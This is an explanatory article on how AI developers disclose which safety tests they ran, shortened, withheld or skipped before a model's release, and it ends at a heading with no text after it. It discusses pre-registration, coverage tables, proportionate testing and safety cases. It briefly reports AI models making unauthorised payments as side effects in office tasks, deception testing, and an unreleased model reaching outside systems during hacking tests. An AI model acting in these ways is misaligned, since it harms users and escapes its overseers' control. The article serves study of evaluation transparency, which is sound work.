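# Disclosing which safety tests were run, skipped or cut short before an AI model's release

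## What a safety report covers and how gaps arise

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran, their results, and the safeguards that limit the model's use. The developer writes the card and chooses and runs most of the tests itself. Outsiders can check only part of the result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares cards from three companies. Simula's researchers found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because these depended on in-house test software, large computing budgets or settings closed to the public. They found similar practices across the industry.

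Readers therefore take much of a card on trust, so it matters whether they can at least see which tests took place. Four developers and two testing bodies come up often in this subject. The developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok. METR is an American nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own and studies companies' safety policies. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models, often before their release.

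### From checkpoint to launch

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals during training, and start safety testing on them well before the model is finished. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, for example, testers learn little about its knowledge of them.

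A company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, largely determines what the tests look for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add stronger protections, and nine state when or how often testing should happen, usually during training, before release and after it. The most common concerns are that a model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. A framework therefore gives readers a rough list of areas in which to expect tests, but it usually doesn't specify the tests.

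Outside evaluators tend to get access late, when the model is nearly finished. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave access to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research (which looks for deception by models), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and four private companies that tried to break the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes how the company's leadership decided to launch the model after an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. Both had an internal safeguards report to consult. The public card summarizes that report but omits details that could help attackers.

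The card normally comes out on launch day, but it can change afterwards. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September. It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and added appendices on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on an agent product called dots. Other cards rely on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so readers need all three documents for a full account.

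A report's length doesn't show whether it is complete, either. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and a regular reader of such cards admitted to skipping parts of it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Most people get a much shorter account. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), an Anthropic manager told the news site Axios that Fable 5 had gone through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and external adversarial testing. That description doesn't show how many tests were run.

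### Five dimensions of coverage

Coverage means who ran which safety tests, on which version of the model, in which configuration, and for how long. A report can describe four of these thoroughly but give little detail about the fifth.

A safety report may not show whether a company ran a particular test. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared the model cards of eight companies. For automated AI research, it summarised tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It marked the other five companies, including xAI, "Not Mentioned". An outsider can't be more definite, because a company that never considered such a test would publish the same card as one that ran it and withheld the result.

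Anthropic reports results from the final snapshot of a model by default and notes exceptions. For Mythos 5.1, its biology experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic suspects that this snapshot was somewhat weaker at open-ended science than the final one, and says this modestly lowered its confidence in the assessment.

Safety results depend on which configuration and tools were tested, because the same model can behave quite differently with different instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI tested its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic office applications and counted harmful side effects such as unauthorised payments. The rate was 18.8% for the model alone and 8.0% once it had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI published both figures. Either one alone would have been accurate but would have given readers a wrong idea of the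 other setting.

Safety test results can depend on how many days an evaluator has with the model and how many hours the model has for a task. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a web browser, it took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit. The build it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. A test with a one-day limit would have recorded that Astra failed to break in.

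Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and outside groups ran additional ones. Outside testers have less reason to flatter the model, but they often have less access to it. For example, Apollo Research had no access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5, two releases back.

### Kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a test or configuration that a reader would expect to find in the report but that testers covered only partly or not at all. Gaps arise in at least seven ways.

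| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Never planned | OpenAI did not require tests for its highest level of biological danger on GPT-6 Luna, which had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the level beneath. |
| Planned and not run | Google DeepMind ran five tests from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on Gemini 2.5 Pro and omitted two over security concerns about internet access, according to the Future of Life Institute. |
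| Started and abandoned | The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra when it works as an agent. |
| Shortened | Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and cited the limited window as one reason why its low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence. |
| Run only on another model or checkpoint | Anthropic's biology experts mostly tested an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1. |
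| Run and not reported | OpenAI measured Astra's control over its own written reasoning on five sets of problems and published results for three, adding that these tracked the full set closely. |
| Retired | OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests because recent models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. |

Some of these examples are hard to assign to a row, even though the gaps were disclosed. "Not able to complete" could mean that the British institute started the tests without finishing them, or that it never started them. Google DeepMind may have ruled out its two tests from the start, in which case they belong in the top row. The three-day test counts as shortened only if someone had planned a longer one.

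The table also includes only examples that developers chose to mention, a bias that more research would not remove. A test that a company ran and never mentioned leaves nothing to cite, so readers cannot tell from system cards alone how common that kind of gap is.

A gap is not necessarily a fault. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-6 Luna seems sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the danger line on the harder tests, so a model that does worse than it on the easier tests is unlikely to cross that line. But readers can judge this reasoning only because OpenAI disclosed it.

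### Twelve tests planned, eight reported

Suppose a company plans twelve safety tests for a new model and runs nine. In its system card, the company reports eight tests and doesn't mention the other four. The model passed all eight, meaning that its results stayed within the safety limits the company itself had set.

If the company reports honestly, a reader can conclude that the model passed these eight tests in the version and configuration that the card names, but little else. The reader doesn't know that the company planned twelve tests, so the eight passes could be out of eight, twelve or forty. A reader who knew the number could conclude that the model passed at least two thirds of the planned tests, with the results of the other third unknown.

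The ninth test, which the company ran but left out, is the most troubling of the four. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as broken grading software or a result that duplicated another one, or the model may have failed. To work out how much the reader loses by not knowing, we can make the simplifying assumptions that a safer model has a 90% chance of passing any one test, a riskier model has a 70% chance, and the tests are independent.

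If the company leaves out one of its nine tests for a reason unrelated to the result, the eight published tests will all be clean passes with probability *p*⁸, where *p* is the model's chance of passing each test. If the company instead always leaves out the worst result, it can publish eight clean passes whenever the model fails at most one of the nine tests, which has probability *p*⁹ + 9(1 − *p*)*p*⁸.

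| What the company leaves out | Chance of eight clean passes, safer model | Chance of eight clean passes, riskier model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test unrelated to its result | 43% | 6% | 7.5 to 1 |
| The worst result | 77% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly eight passes point to the safer model. Leaving out the worst result cuts it by almost half, because the omission helps the riskier model more. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the omission multiplies the chance of a clean card by 9 − 8*p*, which is 1.8 for the safer model and 3.4 for the riskier one. In practice, a single model's tests tend to go well or badly together, so the true figures would differ. The reader would still have to guess which row applies, because the two companies publish identical cards.

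The three tests that never ran raise a milder version of the same doubt. The eight passes are just as strong as evidence if the staff ran out of time, but if they skipped the tests they expected to go badly, the published results are again a favourable selection. The subjects of the three tests also matter. If they were the only ones on cyberattacks, the card contains no evidence on that subject, since the eight passes cover only biology and deception.

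Developers could clear up most of this uncertainty by adding a line for each missing test, such as "not run, test environment unfinished" or "run, result unusable because the grader failed". There are two main positions on whether they owe readers these lines.

On the full-accounting view, a safety report should say whether the developer completed, shortened, abandoned or retired each planned evaluation, or relied on a result from an earlier model instead. Readers cannot weigh the published results without knowing the full set the developer chose them from.

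Supporters of proportionate testing think a developer needs to run new tests only on what has changed since the last model, and can give a short reason for not testing the rest. They argue that most of the skipped tests would repeat a known result, and that listing them would add pages to a document few people finish.

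## The case for reporting the status of every planned test

In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends more computing power on each answer. OpenAI published no separate system card for it and referred readers to the card for o3. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI until 2024, objected in a public reply. He wrote that if the company had skipped a full assessment under its safety framework because the results would barely differ, or because staff had other launches to prepare, "they should just say that".

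The full-accounting view requires only reporting, so a company that planned twelve tests and ran three would satisfy it by giving the status of the other nine. Brundage didn't insist that OpenAI run the missing tests, and a supporter of proportionate testing could accept both of the reasons he imagined. He was also thinking about habits inside the company, and warned that lax processes, corner-cutting and groupthink "get more dangerous each day". A team would have to find a reason for skipping a test if it had to publish one.

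Researchers have made a similar complaint about much fuller reports. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (*PREP-Eval*, 2026) looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little on why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tried others. When developers gave a reason, it was mostly that the benchmark was popular. The researchers argue that without more information, outsiders can't tell a representative set of results from a flattering selection.

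### What selective reporting does to the evidence

A developer can make a model look better than it is without writing anything false. Carro and colleagues list some ways to do this: publishing only the benchmarks on which the model does well, comparing it with rivals only when the comparison is favourable, or picking the metric that gives the best score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. A team that scores one test in several ways can therefore choose which result to report.

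The damage grows quickly with the number of hidden results. Suppose the company that publishes eight clean passes now runs *N* tests, publishes eight passes whenever it has them, and leaves out everything else. The safer and riskier models are still 90% and 70% likely to pass any one test. The company can publish its eight passes if at least eight of the *N* tests go well. The probability of that is the sum of C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 8 to *N*, where *p* is again the model's chance of passing any one test and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *N*.

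| Tests actually run | Chance of eight publishable passes, safer model | Chance of eight publishable passes, riskier model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 6% | 7.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 93% | 38% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 12 | 99.6% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 |

With four tests hidden, the eight passes give almost no evidence of whether the model is the safer or the riskier one. If the reader could see all twelve results, and four were failures, the evidence would favor the riskier model, which is nearly eleven times as likely as the safer one to produce that record.

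Selective reporting also hurts honest companies. If a company runs eight tests and passes them all, readers who see only those results can't rule out that it ran twelve and left four out, so they have to discount the eight passes. Avoiding that discount is probably a developer's best reason to publish a table showing the status of every planned test.

Readers can infer bad news from silence only when they know that a result exists. If everyone knew which companies had tested their models on cyberattacks, those with good results would have every reason to publish them, and readers would infer that the others had bad results. But when readers don't know whether a test took place, they can't tell a company that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

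### A plan fixed in advance

Listing the planned tests before the results come in prevents a developer from leaving one out unnoticed. Scientists call this practice pre-registration. Before collecting data, a team files a dated document that sets out its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Anyone can later compare the plan with the published study and see what is missing or new.

Carro and colleagues have adapted this to AI in a protocol with six phases. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation, and writes and files a project plan before it collects data, analyses them and draws conclusions. The team then files the final report alongside the original plan and must explain every departure from that plan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a similar step for adversarial testing. Before deciding on release, a developer would register which harms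 it is looking for, how rare a failure it wants to be able to detect, how it will sample the model's answers, and which results would change its decision. The developer could not then reframe a disappointing result as an answer to a different question.

Pre-registration lets a team change its test plan as long as it reports the changes. The team may drop a test if its environment breaks, or add one nobody had thought of if the model does something odd in its first week. People who object that pre-registration would prevent evaluators from adapting their plans often miss this.

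Disclosing a gap in testing also helps other people decide what to test. Outside evaluators with a few days before launch could use that time better if they knew which tests the developer had abandoned. Academics can run some of the missing tests after release, through the interface customers use. They have plenty of room to contribute. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Independent results were more common for safety benchmarks than for other kinds.

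Outside researchers cannot fill every gap. Some tests need a model without its usual safeguards or a view of its written reasoning, which only the developer or a government institute with special access would have. A public list of untested weaknesses could also help attackers decide where to start. A developer could address that concern by giving the sensitive entries to an outside body and saying so in the card, but most readers would once more have to rely on trust.

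### The model from medicine

Medicine has worked on the same problem for longer and with higher stakes. Drug companies have a strong incentive to report that their drugs work. In the early 2000s, Merck obscured worrying heart data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues cite this as a warning for AI companies in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard.

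Doctors and editors responded with two tools. One is trial registration, which fixes what the researchers will measure. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a new trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Each registry entry names the trial's primary outcome (the main thing it will measure, such as deaths within a year) and its secondary outcomes.

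The other device, the CONSORT flow diagram, accounts for people. CONSORT is a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, first published in 1996. Its diagram starts with everyone the researchers considered for the trial and follows them through assignment to a treatment, follow-up and analysis. Side boxes give the number who dropped out at each stage and why, such as not meeting the criteria, moving away or stopping because of side effects. If 200 people started and the analysis covers 170, the side boxes must account for the other 30.

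A system card could use the same kind of diagram. For the company in the example, it would fit on half a page and start with the twelve planned tests. A side box would list the three that never ran, with a reason for each. The other nine would continue to the next level, where another side box would list the test that ran but whose result the company left out. The bottom level would show the eight tests whose results the company reported.

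*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), by Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, examined 323 trials from 2008. Researchers had properly registered only 147 of them, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. In 46 of those (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

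Ten years later, reporting was not much better. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked every trial that five top medical journals published over six weeks against its registry entry or protocol. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that required a letter of correction, and the journals published 23 of those letters. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes each without declaring them.

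These figures suggest that a plan won't necessarily make people report honestly. But they support the claim that a plan exposes omissions. Goldacre's team could count the missing outcomes only because the researchers had written them down in advance, and nobody can do the same count for system cards.

The comparison with medicine is inexact in two important ways. A trial usually has one primary outcome and a treatment that stays the same throughout, while a developer runs dozens of tests on a model that is still changing. Registration also has force in medicine because journals can reject papers, whereas a company can publish its own system card without an editor's approval.

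### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests so far, in August 2025. The team included people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research centre GovAI and Stanford University. Three lead authors each expanded an older checklist separately, then merged the results. The team revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They then had five people score two real model reports with a near-final version to see whether different readers would reach the same verdict, and reworded the criteria afterwards.

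The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The points measure only how well a developer describes its tests, so a report on badly designed tests can score full marks if the description lets readers see the flaws. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a later paper by three of STREAM's authors, compares company reports with the STREAM criteria.

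The criteria on coverage require a developer to name the model version it tested and state whether it released that version. To earn the full point, a developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. If a developer used only some of a test's questions, it must give the original number of questions and explain how it chose the subset, since a selection of unusually hard questions could make a capable model look weak. It must also state how long its safety staff had to consider the results before launch. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of haste.

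Two further rules come close to the full-accounting view. A developer must either report results under different conditions, such as with and without safeguards, or state that it ran no such comparison. It must also explain why if it has no human scores to compare with the model's. The reason for this second rule is that readers can't tell whether an unexplained omission was considered or careless, which is equally true when a whole test is missing.

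But STREAM's criteria apply to the evaluations that appear in a report, and none calls for a list of the evaluations that a developer planned. Suppose a company planned ten biology tests, left out seven because it disliked the results and described the other three impeccably. It could still earn nearly every point. The main obstacle would be a criterion on the overall conclusion, which requires a developer to mention any other important evidence behind its judgement of risk. In an example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary company discloses twelve threat scenarios that it tested internally and can't publish in detail. The criterion would reveal a hidden test that influenced the decision, if the company is honest about what influenced it, but not a test that staff abandoned halfway or never started.

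A developer also gets credit only for what is in the report itself, even if the same information is public elsewhere. A card that refers readers to two earlier cards for details, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did, would lose points for every detail that appears only in those earlier cards.

Other checklists from 2025 and 2026 have the same gap or only partly fill it. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even rigorous evaluations offer little insight when people report them selectively, and proposes six kinds of context to disclose, including the scope of the evaluation and the resources the auditors had. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, sets out a minimum in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It says evaluators should give the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of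 interest. The list has no item for tests that weren't run. ISED also thinks disclosure should be proportionate to the risk a system poses, which is closer to the other camp's view.

Reuel and colleagues go furthest, with a framework drawn from a review of 52 papers that includes pre-registering the design and recording how the final run differed from the plan. They built a website that applies part of the framework to public results and shows which fields are empty. The field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks on the site. This may slightly understate how common pre-registration is, because the databases that feed the site were not built to collect such links, and a company that filed its plan privately wouldn't show up. Still, *Safety Under Scaffolding* also concluded, by a different route, that pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

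### The columns of a coverage table

No existing standard supplies a coverage table, so anyone who wants one has to put it together from parts. Most of the columns have a precedent, with the important exception of the status column.

| Column | What the developer enters | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk | The name of the test and the danger it concerns | McCaslin and colleagues, for reported tests |
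| Date planned | When the test entered the plan, and where a dated copy is | Carro and colleagues |
| Status | Completed, shortened, abandoned, carried forward, retired or not planned | None |
| Model and configuration | Checkpoint, safeguards and harness, and how they differ from the released product | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, and any tie to the developer | ISED |
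| Planned and actual extent | Number of questions, runs and days, before and after any cut | McCaslin and colleagues, for questions |
| Reason for any change | Why and when the plan changed, and whether staff had seen results by then | Carro and colleagues, for the explanation |
| Result | The score, or who holds it if the developer can't publish it | McCaslin and colleagues |

The result column should never be blank. If a developer ran a test but left its result out of the report, the status column would still list the test as completed, and only an entry such as "withheld, grader failed" would reveal the omission. The status column also wouldn't distinguish a test cancelled in week one because the budget ran out from one cancelled in week three after half the results were in, which is why there is a question about whether staff had already seen results.

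The "not planned" category needs a limit, because the list of tests that nobody planned is endless. A workable rule would be to include every risk named in the company's safety framework and every test in its previous card. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to list the harder biology tests it did not require for GPT-6 Luna, which it disclosed anyway. A company that had never considered a risk would still not have to list any tests for it, and a better framework may be the only remedy.

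### A plan that nobody can check

If a company keeps its plan private and undated, staff can delete an awkward test from it the week before launch. The coverage table will then show every planned test as completed. That would be worse than having no table, because readers would trust the results more.

Carro and colleagues discuss a similar trick, which they call "post-registration", in which a team runs the study, looks at the results, and then files the plan as though it had been written beforehand. They propose outside review, because a team that has already collected its data will find it hard to make changes that reviewers request. Safety testing complicates matters because developers test checkpoints throughout training. By the time they have a release candidate, they have a fair idea which tests it will fail, so earlier results can shape any plan they file then. The protocol also offers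 a partial fix, which is to decide at the outset which tests developers will use to track progress and which they will use to judge the finished model.

A company's need to keep its test plan secret is easier to deal with. The company can upload the plan to a public archive that records the date and keeps the contents hidden until the company releases them. It can also leave a copy with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. Or it can use a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. The company publishes the string before testing and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then check that the two match, because changing even one word of the plan would produce a different string. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, which is a request for funding and therefore not a neutral source, proposes to build tools for dated commitments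 that reveal later changes.

A matching string proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. A company could file five plans and later reveal the one that best fits its results. To prevent this, a register would have to show how many plans each company filed for each model. The date also doesn't prove that the company filed the plan before testing began.

The cleanest way round that last difficulty is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how this can work. The researchers first tested their method on 14 models that were already public. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the 11 configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the thresholds for judging the results. Six eligible models came out afterwards, so the researchers could not have seen those models'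 results before registering the plan. They ran the registered analysis on each, treating the first, Grok 4.20, as the real test and the other five as follow-ups.

A developer could do much the same by publishing the test list for its next model while the current one is still in training. This would work well for tests repeated across releases, but less well for tests of new abilities, which a developer may not think of until it sees the model. The developer would have to add those to the list later and date each addition.

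Someone also has to compare the plan with the report. Goldacre's team did this for medicine, effectively as volunteers, and the journals usually didn't print the team's corrections. Professional auditors could also do it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. An auditor with access to internal records could check a coverage table against the log of what the company ran, which would expose a rewritten plan even if nobody had dated the original.

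All this takes time, which is short before a launch. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines or routine evaluations with settled methods, and much pre-release testing fits that description. They also think the protocol is most valuable where results serve as evidence in high-stakes decisions, as they do in much of the same testing. But a coverage table doesn't require the whole six-phase protocol. For a routine release, a developer could start from the list it used last time, mark the changes, date it, and file it before testing begins.

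## The case for testing only what has changed

A developer's previous test list often needs few changes because the model itself has changed little. Supporters of proportionate testing see little point in running the whole list again, and companies already reason this way about safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a "proportional" approach that applies the strictest safeguards to the riskiest models, and Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Testing and safeguards draw on the same limited pool of experts and computing power.

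### What repeat tests cost

New releases come quickly, and many are variants of models the company has already tested. Within four weeks of launching Astra, OpenAI added two smaller models and an agent product to its card. A full assessment can take longer than that. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish each one within about a month of when its policy required it. If a company released a model every six weeks and took a month to assess each one, it would spend almost nine months of the year on full assessments, and many of the results would be close to the previous ones.

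Anthropic has tried frequent testing and backed away from it. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a full round at least every three months. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval. The policy's changelog explains that the old schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. In a review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, and that the extra days improved the tests because staff used them to get better at drawing out the model's full abilities. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model reason step by step. A test with that flaw would underestimate the next model too, so the time is better spent fixing the test than repeating it.

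This is useful evidence, though Anthropic was explaining its own missed deadline and gave no figures for how much the delay had helped.

Tests also compete with other safety work for resources. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new continuous monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Supporters of proportionate testing would rather use the remaining resources where a dangerous result is most likely. OpenAI did roughly that with Astra. Staff ran more tests after an early assessment suggested that the model might reach the company's highest level of danger for cyberattacks. OpenAI then announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level.

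### A light check before a full one

Proportionate testing works like medical screening, in which everyone gets a quick test and only people with a worrying result get a more thorough one. Some made-up numbers show how much this can save and where it can go wrong.

Suppose a company makes ten releases a year, and one of them is far more capable than the last model it tested fully. A full assessment takes 100 days of expert time and a light check takes five. Assessing every release in full would take 1,000 days. Suppose instead that the company gives every release a light check and fully assesses only those that are flagged. If the check has a 90% chance of flagging the big jump and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, the company will need 1.8 full assessments a year on average, for a total of 230 days. It will also miss a big jump about once a decade.

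If the light check catches the jump only 60% of the time, testing time falls to 200 days a year, and the company misses a jump every two and a half years. Nobody would notice the problem from the budget, since the testing programme would seem more efficient. The case for proportionate testing therefore depends heavily on how often the light check misses something, and outsiders can't judge that unless the company describes the check.

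### When company rules call for a new assessment

A company that tests selectively needs a rule for when a new assessment is due. In late 2025, METR found no rule on the timing of tests in the policies of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have one, and each company's first version set a numerical threshold.

The number was a multiple of "effective compute", which combines the computing power a company uses in training with improvements in its methods. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. The rules that the three companies published in 2026 contain no such multiples. Those rules are in the July version of Anthropic's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May document on how the company meets Californian and European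 law.

| Company | First rule | Trigger in 2026 | Regular interval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test after fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months (2023) | A released model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Risk Report on all released models every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | Test after sixfold growth in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (2024) | First release of a new frontier model; for later versions, "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | No set interval |
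| OpenAI | Test whenever effective compute more than doubles (2023) | Release of a covered model; afterwards, signs that the basis for accepting its risks "has been materially undermined" | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |

Anthropic's rule has changed the most. In 2025, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the main training. The company counted months because it had no good way to measure those improvements. If a model was below both limits, the rule was that "no further testing is necessary", although a senior official could still order a full assessment.

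Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead published periodic Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these include the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. The current trigger therefore determines when Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis between reports, and no longer determines when it must run tests. The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also envisage one analysis for "a broad category of models", so that a developer needn't write a new one for each release.

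Any rule of this kind needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters when a company improves its models in small steps. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first four releases after a full assessment then have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so the fourth passes a fourfold limit. No release would pass that limit if each were compared only with the one before it.

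In April 2026 Anthropic compared new models with those in its latest Risk Report. By July it was comparing new models with every model whose risks it had analysed in public, including in a system card. A series of small upgrades, each with a short analysis in its system card, might therefore never trigger a separate analysis. Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every released model and come at least twice a year.

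Google DeepMind avoids the problem by comparing each later version with the last one it assessed in full. After each round of post-training, staff look at the new version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of the company's danger tests. A full assessment is required only if the model has improved greatly and Google believes the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The company tries to leave a margin for error by setting "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

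OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before release. Its rule on later updates also covers new uses of a model and connections to other OpenAI products if they materially increase the risk. OpenAI decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers one unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company with frequent launches could use the last exception repeatedly, although each new model in scope would need its own report. For updated models, OpenAI says only that it "may" run what it calls light-touch evaluations.

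These rules could soon change again. OpenAI (2026) calls an older document, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal hacking tests. eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the framework, largely written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own.

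Companies had good reasons to drop the numbers. A multiple of effective compute misses much of what a model gains from better tools or further training, and research can quickly make a fixed method obsolete. Outsiders could rarely have checked the multiples anyway without details of the training. But a number makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of a test. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its rule contained a deadline, and a company can't measure lateness under a rule that depends on the word "significantly".

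### Safety cases

Supporters of proportionate testing also question whether companies should be asked for a list of tests. A company deciding on a release needs to know whether the model is safe enough, and it can't learn that from the wrong kinds of tests, however many it runs. A safety case addresses this question directly with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers use safety cases for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and railways.

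A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's decision not to require the hardest biology tests for GPT-6 Luna makes a simple example:

- **Main claim:** Luna is below the highest level of biological danger.
- **Evidence:** GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below that level on the hardest tests, and Luna scored lower than Sol on every easier test.
- **Assumption:** a model that does worse on the easier tests won't do better on the harder ones.

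Readers can see that a test is missing here because the stated assumption takes its place. Critics can also challenge that assumption directly. For instance, it would be much weaker if OpenAI had given Luna extra training in some advanced area of biology.

Anthropic moved towards this approach in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous level. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This seriously challenges pre-registration, since a plan filed in March may be a poor one by June, and recording each revision takes time. Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of its critical levels, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release.

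A safety case changes which omissions a developer needs to report. Readers lose little if the report leaves out a test that wouldn't affect the strength of the argument, but the developer has to disclose any step that relies on an old result, or on an assumption in place of a result. Otherwise the argument is incomplete. A safety case also makes a long report easier to use, because a reader who knows which six results support the decision can go straight to them in a 319-page card. Anthropic plans to cover similar models together in its Risk Reports to avoid repetition, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings".

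Safety cases even have an advantage over coverage tables for risks that a company never considered. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a compelling case that the company wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Staff can still miss a threat, but they have to look for missing ones, and a critic can challenge the case by naming one.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it want to reach a particular conclusion. In the earlier example of a company that ran nine tests and reported eight, the eight passes could support an argument that seemed complete without the ninth result. If the ninth test was a failure, the argument would be misleading, and readers couldn't detect the omission from the argument alone. Requiring the writers to include evidence against their claim would help, but only if someone can compare the argument with the company's records.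 If a company publishes neither its safety case nor its list of tests, the public can't judge the release decision by either method.

### Whether naming gaps helps attackers

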